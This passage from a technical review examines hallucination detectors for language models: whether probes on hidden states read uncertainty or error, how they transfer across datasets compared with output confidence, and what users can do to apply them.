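A direction that separates correct from false answers on several tasks could be tracking how unsure the model is rather than whether the answer is true, because models make more mistakes when they are unsure, whatever the subject. But uncertainty and error don't always coincide, as two examples from Orgad and colleagues show. They had Mistral-7b-instruct answer trivia questions 30 times each. When asked which letter appears in no US state's name, the model was unsure, but half its answers were right: it gave the correct answer, Q, fifteen times and X fifteen times. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it consistently gave a wrong answer, choosing Caerleon 29 times and the correct town, Blaenavon, once.

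A detector that reads uncertainty would give Q a higher hallucination score than Caerleon. It could still do well on a dataset where most mistakes are guesses. Suppose it separates unsure errors from correct answers with an AUROC of $a$, and cannot tell confident errors from correct answers at all. If a share $c$ of the errors are confident, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - c)\,a + 0.5\,c$$

With $a = 0.9$, the detector scores 0.82 if 20% of the errors are confident and 0.62 if 70% are. Such a detector would transfer partly to almost any task, and its score on each task would depend on what share of the model's errors are confident.

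### Transfer compared with output confidence

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between ten datasets with four models, two versions each of Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. For each target dataset, they picked the layer and token that worked best on it, trained probes at that position on the other nine datasets, and tested them on the target. This slightly favours transfer, because they used the target's labels to choose the position. Most scores were above 0.5, but they reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so no score could be below 0.5.

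They then subtracted from the probes' scores the score of a detector that needs no training and no hidden states. It uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. Probes trained on other datasets rarely beat this detector, except between tasks that need similar skills. These were factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles) and common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI). They also found that probes transferred better from TriviaQA to math problems than in the opposite direction, but could not explain why.

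The table gives the logit score for Mistral-7b-instruct next to that of a probe trained on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Lowest logit (AUROC) | Probe trained on the dataset (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Movies | Who played a given role | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA with documents | The same, with source texts | 0.67 | 0.75 |
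| Natural Questions with documents | Google searches, with source texts | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Math | Arithmetic problems | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Winobias | Whom a pronoun refers to, with gender stereotypes | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.54 | 0.93 |

On the datasets they were trained on, the probes beat the logits by 0.20 on average. Most of that lead disappears on other datasets, which suggests that a probe learns something specific to its training dataset plus something general that is about as informative as output confidence. The simplified example of two tasks with a small shared axis showed the same pattern, and uncertainty is a plausible candidate for that axis.

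Orgad and colleagues infer that the transfer probably comes from information already visible in the logits. Their subtraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and rank different answers correctly. They don't report the correlation between the probe's scores and the logits, which would be more direct evidence. Output confidence also can't easily explain the gains within the common-sense group, because the logits are close to useless on those three datasets. A probe that transfers there must be using something else, possibly something as narrow as the task format, since Winobias and Winogrande both require the model to resolve a pronoun.

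### Varied answers and repeated mistakes

If probes read uncertainty, they should be good at recognizing questions on which the model's answers vary and bad at recognizing questions on which it repeats the same mistake. Orgad and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions into types based on the model's 30 answers to each. For each type, they then trained a probe to distinguish it from the others, using the hidden states from one ordinary answer to each question.

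| Type of question | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Refusal in at least half the attempts | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| Same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |

The pattern fits the idea that detectors read uncertainty instead of error, but each probe separates one type from everything else, including other errors. The 0.59 therefore doesn't measure how well a hallucination detector catches confident errors. A probe could fail to tell repeated mistakes from varied ones and still identify both as mistakes.

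Repeated mistakes were much easier to recognize on other datasets, with scores of 0.79 to 0.90 on Winobias and 0.69 to 0.91 on math. Each Winobias question has only two candidates, so unless the model is split between them, it is either consistently right or consistently wrong. A probe that read only uncertainty could not separate those two groups. The probes may have learned which sentences mislead the model, a cue that is useful on Winobias but would not help with trivia. For example, "she" refers to the developer in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and models often get such sentences wrong because they follow the stereotype.

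In another experiment, a probe chose among the 30 answers to each question. On questions that the model mostly got wrong but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy a lot, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points. The measure of uncertainty for a whole question cannot help choose an answer, because it is the same for all of them. Part of the gain may come from how these questions were selected, since any rule that ignores how often the model gave an answer would sometimes pick a rare correct one. But such a rule would also lower accuracy on questions that the model mostly got right, and the probe did not. The probe evidently had some information about which answer was correct, at least on the dataset it was trained on.

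### False answers built on strong associations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors by examining how a model produces them. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly. The same association can lead it to wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The researchers expected the hidden states to look alike in both cases.

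To find such errors, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about the subject. They called the rest unassociated. They then trained and tested detectors on correct answers and one kind of error at a time:

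| Detector (AUROC) | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

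The method in the last row needs no access to the model, yet it scores within 0.08 of the best probe on unassociated errors. These errors mostly concern obscure people and places, so a probe could flag them by detecting unfamiliar names.

The low score reflects a limit on how well the detectors can catch these errors, not a failure of transfer, because they had trained on associated errors from the same collection. However, some of the contrast between the two kinds of error comes from how Cheang and colleagues selected them. They chose the associated errors because they depend heavily on the subject, as correct answers do, and the unassociated ones because they don't. The selection could also raise the probes' scores a little. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so part of a probe's 0.69 could come from recognizing unusually strong dependence.

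A change of topic alone could lower a detector's score, according to the formula above. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. If the scores for each kind of error stayed the same, answer probability would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the whole collection and 0.75 on the most popular subjects.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

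Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, measured accuracy and uncertainty separately on unfamiliar questions. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. They call this probability the model's accuracy on the question. They also computed its output consistency,

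$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, its consistency is 0.69, whichever option it prefers. Its accuracy is 0.9 if that option is correct and only 0.03 if it isn't.

The training questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training. The trained predictions correlated well with accuracy (0.73 on average). On medical questions, however, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although on many questions the model chose the correct option less than 25% of the time. On arithmetic, where the test category closely resembled the training categories, the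 correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions switched to tracking consistency more closely than accuracy. Across individual questions, the predictions also shifted towards consistency as the distance from the training questions grew. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

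Fine-tuning changed the models' hidden states as well as the linear readout applied to them, whereas a normal probe has to use the hidden states as they are. The result is still relevant to probes because these models had far more freedom to learn a general sign of error, with about 80,000 to 100,000 training steps, yet their predictions mostly tracked consistency on unfamiliar material. When Yax and colleagues moved the readout to the middle of the network, where detectors usually work best, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. However, their models made each prediction before answering, so the experiment cannot show what a probe might learn from the exact answer tokens.

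Consistency is often a poor substitute for accuracy. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), a model gives the same answer in eight of ten attempts, but on a hard science benchmark such answers might be correct only 35% of the time.

### Probes against output confidence on the same dataset

Output confidence can also outperform probes that are tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions. For the five models with at least 410 million parameters, confidence in the answer's tokens scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and the best probe between 0.66 and 0.73. Confidence led by 0.10 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B. Its lead for the other three was at most 0.04, which could be chance with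 so few questions. The probe scored higher only for the two smallest models, by 0.03 and 0.01.

These probes were handicapped by having only about 400 training answers and by reading the state just before the answer or at one of its first few tokens, which may miss the exact answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues used up to 10,000 training answers and read the exact answer tokens, and their probes beat output scores on most datasets. On TriviaQA, though, the results were close for their base models, which had no training to follow instructions. The best output score was 0.85 against 0.84 for the probe in Mistral-7b, and both scored 0.82 in Llama-3-8b. Output confidence is therefore hard to beat on factual recall, and probes have their largest leads on tasks like Winobias and NLI.

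A probe that beats output confidence may still be reading uncertainty. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7b, the best output-based measure scored only 0.75 on TriviaQA, while the probe stayed at 0.85. Instruction tuning may have made the output probabilities express the model's uncertainty less well but left the information in the hidden states. These comparisons show whether a probe adds anything to the output, which is useful for choosing a detector, but not what it adds.

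Roy and colleagues see timing as the main advantage of probes. A probe gave some warning before the model had written a word, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Truth probes on a model playing a role

Besides uncertainty or error, a probe could respond to what the speaker in the text would be expected to say. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models said that 41% to 89% of the false statements people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. Linear truth probes also shifted towards "true" on these statements. A probe for factual error should have given the same readings with and without the role, because the role doesn't change the facts.

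Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the hidden states, but this reduced the role's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. The probed directions therefore correlate with the answer but do little to produce it. A model could store the same information in several directions, though, and Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the shift. Roy and colleagues found something similar for hallucinations. They pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction at six strengths in each of their seven models, and this never turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

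*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a much smaller shift. The researchers had models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B, play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They compared false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light, with false claims on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. Fine-tuning a model to play the role changed what it said far more than it changed the readings of truth probes. When challenged, the model playing Darwin largely withdrew its claim about the aether. The probes still rated the accepted falsehoods somewhat higher than the rejected ones, so both studies found a shift in the same direction.

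The two studies used different models, roles and measures, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. Anthropic reports, in a related result, that standard truth probes often classified false facts as true when researchers had implanted them in a model, either with a prompt or by training on synthetic documents. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A hallucination detector that did this would, like one that reads uncertainty, pass a false statement that the model rates as likely in the context.

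### How much of the transfer pattern uncertainty explains

Uncertainty best explains why detectors transfer between sets of short factual questions. Output confidence predicts errors well on such questions, and the probes that Azizian and colleagues trained on general knowledge also transferred among their three general-knowledge sets. Uncertainty may also account for much of the success in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. That study left out questions that the model got right only some of the time, so all the correct answers were consistent, while the wrong ones could vary. Such data is ideal for a detector that reads uncertainty.

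A model's uncertainty about a question cannot explain transfer between sets of supplied statements, because it does not distinguish a correct answer from a false one. A probe could still use the probability the model assigns to each supplied answer. This might be enough for plain facts like "A triangle has three sides", but it should fail on popular misconceptions.

A detector that relies on uncertainty can also score below 0.5. If it learned elsewhere to treat varied answers as likely errors, it would rank the answers of Cherif's small models in reverse, because those models' correct answers varied more than their wrong ones.

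The near-total failures are harder to explain this way. If a detector separates unsure errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, the figure for answer probability in Llama-3-8B, its score would fall to 0.56 only if 83% of the errors were confident. That is the average transfer score in the six fields that Vaddi and Vaddi tested. About 97% would have to be confident for the score to fall to 0.51, as it did for logistic regression trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD. Shares that high are unlikely across so many tasks, so these detectors probably relied on something other than uncertainty.

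For RAGTruth, a plausible reason is that a model can add a detail the source doesn't support without being uncertain about it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that output probabilities scored only 0.51 on RAGTruth, although other models had written the answers they tested. If uncertainty barely predicts the labels in RAGTruth, training on RAGTruth doesn't teach a probe to use it, even though it might have worked on SQuAD. Uncertainty therefore explains much of the transfer between factual question sets, but little of the performance that detectors lose when they move from RAGTruth to SQuAD.

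## Where transfer succeeds and what improves it

Some detectors keep much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data. These results need as much checking as the failures, because the new data may be easy, closely resemble the training data, or let the detector use the same shortcut it used in training.

### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on the hidden states of the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, using the answers supplied with TruthfulQA. The probe classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% on those eight datasets.

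They then trained the probe on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, using up to 800 answers from each dataset. Average accuracy on the eight test datasets, which belong to three other kinds of task, rose to 69%. Adding training answers from the test datasets raised it to 79%, which serves as the ceiling.

| Test dataset (accuracy, %) | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on 41 datasets from other tasks | Test dataset included in training |
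|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60 | 64 | 67 |
| TriviaQA | 55 | 71 | 75 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 51 | 77 | 83 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 58 | 64 | 90 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 52 | 81 | 96 |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 62 | 71 | 73 |
| HellaSwag (continuations of a description) | 50 | 64 | 74 |
| CoPA (causes and effects) | 47 | 62 | 75 |
| Average | 54 | 69 | 79 |

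The probe trained on other tasks has about two thirds of the ceiling's advantage over guessing. On the three sets of short questions it has 83% of that advantage, but these questions were fairly similar to some of its training data. That data included HotpotQA, which also asks for short answers from memory, and Liu and colleagues treat HotpotQA as a close match when they set up their baselines.

On the two sets of summaries, the probe had only 52% of the ceiling's advantage. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false answers for most datasets that had no ready-made wrong options, so the high ceilings on those datasets may partly reflect its writing style. That style could also have helped transfer, since the model wrote false answers for some of the training datasets. Story Cloze avoids this problem because its wrong endings come with the dataset, and the transferred probe was within about two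 points of the ceiling on it.

All these figures are accuracies, so the near-chance results after training on TruthfulQA may partly come from a misplaced threshold. A simpler probe, based on the difference between average hidden states, and a copy of the whole model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA both scored 50.98% on HellaSwag and 50.00% on CoPA. These scores would match if both gave every answer the same label. Training on 41 datasets may therefore have improved the threshold as well as the ranking, and AUROCs would be needed to separate the two effects.

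The variety of the training data mattered more than its volume. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, but training on 10 answers per dataset (410 in total) worked about as well as training on 800 per dataset. The method still needs thousands of labels, because it also uses 100 labelled answers from each dataset to choose which attention heads to read.

With the simpler probe, accuracy on the eight datasets was 70% for LLaMA-2 7B, 74% for LLaMA-2 13B and 77% for Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that more advanced models have a clearer general truth direction. But the 13B model was also better at judging the answers when asked directly. Its accuracy was 73%, so the probe added only about one percentage point.

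The probe was trained on no data from the eight test datasets, so its success is better evidence of a shared direction than the success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which was trained on every domain it was tested on. The result still conflicts with that of Azizian and colleagues, whose probes did much worse on a seventh dataset after training on six. Azizian and colleagues used fewer datasets, and their models generated the answers instead of being given them. The second difference may matter more, because CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on errors inserted by people generalized poorly to errors that models made themselves. Nobody has yet shown that training on dozens of datasets of supplied answers produces a good detector for generated answers.

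### Observer models trained on RAGTruth

*Grounding Probes* trained linear probes on RAGTruth alone, but some transferred well to HaluEval. Each probe used an observer model that processed the source text, the question and the finished answer. With the four observers, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues, and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries.

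These probes also learned much more from RAGTruth than Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detectors, which scored near chance on it. This is probably partly because the probes had fewer inputs for each training answer. A logistic regression trained on 15,090 answers, with the 5,120 numbers in a Qwen2.5 14B hidden state as inputs, fitted those answers almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9995) but scored only 0.80 on new ones. Its score rose to 0.89 when the researchers first reduced each hidden state to the 512 directions along which the training data varied most. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT had far more inputs and only about 400 training answers, so it was much more likely to memorize them.

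Averaging the hidden states over the answer's tokens also helped. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 answers, this beat reading the second-to-last token by 0.10 to 0.12, even when each method used its own best layer. An unsupported detail can occur anywhere in a long answer, and a single token near the end may retain little information about it. Averaging may explain part of the gap with probes that read only the last token, but it doesn't explain the gap with DRIFT, which also averaged over tokens.

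The observer probes did at least as well as a probe on the writer's own hidden states. On answers by LLaMA-2 7B, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.84, and the logistic regression that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on LLaMA-2 7B's activations scored 0.80. The observer probe was trained on six times as many answers, so the comparison doesn't show that an observer's hidden states contain more information.

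Known shortcuts explain little of the observers' scores on RAGTruth. Flagging every business description would score about 0.72 on this test set, well below the observers' 0.88, and the probes also worked within each task. Ranking answers by length alone scored 0.664. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the best probe's score fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

HaluEval and RAGTruth have different writers and label sources, but they define hallucination similarly, since both supply a source text and most false answers conflict with it. This may be why the probes transferred to HaluEval's questions, while Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes, which had no source text to compare with, scored below 0.5 on HaluEval. Cho and colleagues' ceiling on HaluEval was 0.99, so even 0.943 may fall short of what is possible.

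HaluEval's wording cues could help these probes only if the probes had learned the same cues from RAGTruth. RAGTruth contains no deliberately wrong answers written by a model. It includes ordinary answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but only about 10% of these are hallucinated, compared with 35% of all test answers. A probe that learned to recognize GPT-3.5's style from RAGTruth would therefore associate that style with correct answers, which would lower its score on HaluEval.

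Length is a more plausible shared cue. On RAGTruth's questions, length alone had an AUROC of 0.712, and HaluEval's false answers are also longer than its correct ones. On RAGTruth's summaries, length scored only 0.515, and transfer to HaluEval was also weakest for summaries. The comparison of similar-length answers suggests that length probably doesn't explain the RAGTruth scores, but it could matter more in HaluEval, where answers to questions can differ greatly in length. Repeating that comparison on HaluEval would show how much of the 0.943 is due to length.

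Probes trained on question answering without source texts did much worse on RAGTruth, even with more than 28 times as many labels for three of the four observers. The probes for those three were trained on 428,619 answers, labelled by word overlap with a reference answer, and those for the fourth on 100,000. They scored between 0.64 and 0.72, no better than flagging every business description. They also lacked the reduction to 512 directions and used less precise copies of the models, so the different labels explain only part of the gap.

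The probe worked almost as well on answers from a model it hadn't seen in training. The researchers removed one of RAGTruth's six writer models from the training data and tested the probe on that model's answers. They estimate that this lowers the probe's score by at most about 0.02 on average. All six models date from 2023 and answered the same prompts, so the probe could still do worse on newer models.

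Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, used observers to find the exact token where a hallucination begins, which is a more precise task. They compared detectors that read the hidden states of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with detectors that read those of the much larger Mistral-7B, on answers that Mistral had written to RAGTruth questions. The best SmolLM2 detector scored 0.242 in area under the precision-recall curve, and the best Mistral detector scored 0.221. Random guessing would score 0.005, the share of tokens that start a hallucination.

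The test answers contained only 57 such tokens, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each detector once, so the difference could easily be chance. The two simplest classifiers did better with Mistral's own hidden states. The result supports the idea that a detector doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the answer, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the detectors were trained on other answers from the same model and dataset.

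### Invented names, dates and citations

A detector can also target something narrower than hallucination in general. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. The researchers asked models for long, detailed answers, then had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. A linear probe scores every token, and each entity's score is the highest among its tokens.

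The training data for the main experiments also included TriviaQA answers and totaled about 25,000 answers from five models. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test set (AUROC, 8B / 70B) | Relation to the training data | Output entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | Same source | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.87 |
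| TriviaQA | Same source | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | New prompts | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| MATH (math problems) | New task | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.86 |

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact. This is a fairly mild shift, because the answers are still long and factual and Claude labelled both sets in the same way. However, the probes beat output entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are) by about 0.2 on HealthBench, so they capture more than the uncertainty visible in the output. But on TriviaQA, output entropy slightly outperformed the 8B model's probe.

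*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found output signals weak on long answers. It split Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 200 LongFact prompts into claims and found that neither output probability nor entropy predicted a claim's correctness better than guessing. A claim in a long answer has many tokens, and a model can be uncertain about the claim's phrasing as well as its content. Scoring only the tokens of an entity avoids some of this noise. Orgad and colleagues similarly got better results from the exact answer tokens.

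Errors in Claude's labels limit how much these results can show. When the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If its labels were equally noisy on the models' answers, and half the entities were invented, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.82 against those labels. The probes scored higher than this on long answers, so either Claude makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, or the probes partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes. Predicting those mistakes would also raise the probes' scores on HealthBench, which Claude labelled too.

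MATH is a bigger change because its solutions contain no entities to check. Each solution's score is the highest score among its tokens, so longer solutions tend to score higher. Harder problems may produce both longer solutions and more errors, so length could account for part of the 0.86. For the 8B model, semantic entropy did equally well on MATH without any correctness labels.

In the same study, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the ceiling on TriviaQA, which has short answers. Probes trained only on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 below the ceiling on LongFact, which has long answers, no matter how many training examples they had. This is a problem because short answers are much cheaper to label.

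A stronger version of the probe also trains small additions to the model's weights (LoRA adapters), which raised the AUROC on long answers to about 0.90. The researchers trained one such detector for each of five models on that model's own answers, then used it on answers from the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the detector scored on its own model's answers. Detectors built on larger models did better, and answers from larger models were harder to check. A small model may not know enough to recognize that an obscure name is real.

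The method targets invented entities, so it was not designed to catch false statements that combine real people and places, such as "Barack Obama was born in Chicago". Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes have some training on them. Cheang and colleagues found that errors built on strong associations are also the hardest for ordinary probes to detect. Gupta and Buscaldi mention another approach to long answers, by Han and colleagues (2025), which gives each claim a single factuality score. This approach could cover false relations between real entities, but a system first has to extract the claims from the text.

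Even on familiar data, these detectors miss many errors. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the linear probes caught 58% to 65% of invented entities in long answers. If one entity in ten were invented, fewer than half of the flags would be right, even for a probe that caught 65%. The researchers also had models stop and decline to answer when a token's score was too high. Achieving a meaningful cut in hallucinations this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

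### What DRIFT and CLAP transferred between

Bhatnagar and colleagues report strong transfer for their version of DRIFT. They tested it on only one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using all twelve train-test pairings of TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions (simple questions about people, places and things) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions). The questions in the first three sets all require recalling short facts, so only the six pairings with MMLU-Pro change the question format or type much.

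Most transfer scores were between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector used both the question and the answer. The ceilings were between 0.87 and 0.94, so some transferred detectors must have come close to them. Others did no better than semantic entropy, which scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the same four datasets without using correctness labels from any of them. The ceilings come from the best layer for each dataset, while the transfer tests all used layer 19, which is close to the best layer on WebQuestions.

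The version that uses only the question also transferred, with most scores between 0.72 and 0.88, so the signal it detects must reflect whether the model is likely to know the answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe their method as detecting uncertainty and write that it cannot detect reasoning mistakes or errors learned from false training data. Their results fit the evidence that uncertainty accounts for much of the transfer between sets of factual questions.

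Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on twenty pairings of five factual-recall datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets built from Wikidata. The Wikidata questions ask for a city's country, an athlete's date of birth or a film's cast. For the full set of pairings, they report only CLAP's average percentage gain over other detectors. Depending on the language model, CLAP's AUROC was on average 15% to 45% higher than that of semantic entropy probes, and between 2% lower and 4% higher than that of a linear probe on the layer that worked best in training.

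A relative gain is a poor measure of how well a detector works. A gain of 45% could mean scores of 0.73 against 0.50, or 0.58 against 0.40. In a separate comparison of CLAP designs with Llama-7B, which gives actual scores for two pairings, the best version of CLAP scored 0.574 on the city questions after training on TriviaQA and 0.558 after training on Natural Questions. It scored 0.82 and 0.87 on the datasets it was trained on. A linear classifier fitted to the joined hidden states of all layers scored 0.575 and 0.539 on the city questions.

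These two scores are close to chance, although the questions are about plain facts. Suresh and colleagues don't report how a detector trained on the city questions scores in that comparison, so the task may be hard even for such a detector. Their results support the claim that CLAP often transfers slightly better than single-layer probes, but not the claim that it would be reliable on unfamiliar questions.

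### Adjusting the score without labels

If a new dataset shifts every score by the same amount, a user can correct the threshold with unlabelled answers. The simplest way is to subtract the new answers' average score from each of their scores. This assumes hallucinations are about as common in the new data as in the training data. Let $g$ be the gap between the average scores of hallucinated and correct answers, and $p$ the share of answers that are hallucinated. The overall average then lies $p\,g$ above the average for correct answers. If $p$ falls from 43% in training to 10% in use, the corrected threshold is too low by $0.33\,g$, and the detector raises too many false alarms. Subtracting a constant also can't improve how the detector ranks answers.

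In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues correct the score separately for each answer. They studied simple statistics of a model's internals, such as how diffuse its hidden states are, on supplied answers about arithmetic, history dates and word counts. These statistics differed more between topics than between correct and false answers, so they worked poorly when the topics were mixed.

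Their remedy is to alter the answer and score the altered copies too. For "The answer to 'What is 4 x 3?' is 12", the copies might end in 13, 9 and 15. The method compares the original score with the average score of the copies. Suppose that the score of answer $a$ to question $x$ is $c(x) + e(a)$, where $c(x)$ depends on the question and its subject, and $e(a)$ is 0 for a correct answer and $\delta$ for a false one. If the comparison is a subtraction, the corrected score with $k$ copies is

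$$s(x,a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x,a_i) = e(a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e(a_i)$$

The term $c(x)$ disappears. If the original answer is correct, all the copies are false and the result is $-\delta$. If the original is false, the copies are usually false too and the result is about 0. The correction therefore removes differences between questions as well as between subjects, and can improve the ranking within a single dataset.

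On the mixed data, this raised the AUROC by more than 34 points over the best uncorrected statistic, which must therefore have scored below 0.66. The method doesn't need labels or information about an answer's subject. It does require knowing which part of the answer to alter and how to produce plausible alternatives, which is easy for numbers but hard for a summary. It also requires running the model again for each altered copy.

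The errors in this experiment were also supplied rather than written by the model. When a model writes a false answer itself, that answer may score better than any altered copy. For example, Mistral-7b-instruct's repeated wrong answer, Caerleon, might well score better than a copy naming another town. The correction would then make the false answer look correct, so it could have the same weakness as detectors that read uncertainty.

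### Using a few labels from the new data

Labels from the target dataset can correct both the threshold and the direction. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, up to 800 training answers from each test dataset raised average accuracy by ten points, with the largest gains on summaries. But the probes that Lee and colleagues adapted with 500 labels still scored far below fully trained ones.

The number of labels a probe needs depends on the task. On RAGTruth, the observer probes in *Grounding Probes* did much better when trained on all 15,090 labelled answers than on 5,000, although the two experiments also used different test answers. Short questions may need fewer labels, because each answer contains only one claim and a detector can read the tokens that state it.

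### What a user can do now

A user who can label answers from the new application should first test an existing detector on about 100 of them. If half are hallucinated, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.75 would be clear evidence that the detector does better than chance. If only ten are hallucinated, the standard error is 0.097 and the user needs more labels. If the detector ranks the answers well, the user can also use them to help set its threshold.

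If the ranking is poor, the user can train a linear probe on the new answers, with a strong penalty on large weights. For short answers, the probe should read the exact answer tokens. For long ones, it should average over the answer or score each entity separately. If the user has only a few hundred labels, it is reasonable to add them to varied labelled data from other tasks, given the results of Liu and colleagues. The user should keep some labelled answers for testing and check whether answer length or output confidence detects hallucinations as well as the probe does.

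A user who has only unlabelled answers can still train a detector on the right kind of data. Semantic entropy probes suit short factual questions, and HaloScope is another option if the user can label about 100 answers to choose its settings. The user can also spot an obvious shift from the detector's scores on unlabelled answers, for example if it suddenly flags almost everything, but can't tell from those scores whether the flagged answers are wrong.

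Without data from the new application, the choice of detector depends on the type of answer the user expects. For short factual questions, output confidence or semantic entropy is a sensible default, since transferred probes seldom beat output confidence by much. For answers based on a source text, the released probes from *Grounding Probes* have the best transfer results so far, though only on HaluEval. For long factual answers, a user can train an entity probe on the public data from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. The correct threshold is unknown in all three cases, so it is safer to use the scores to decide which answers a person checks first than to block answers automatically.
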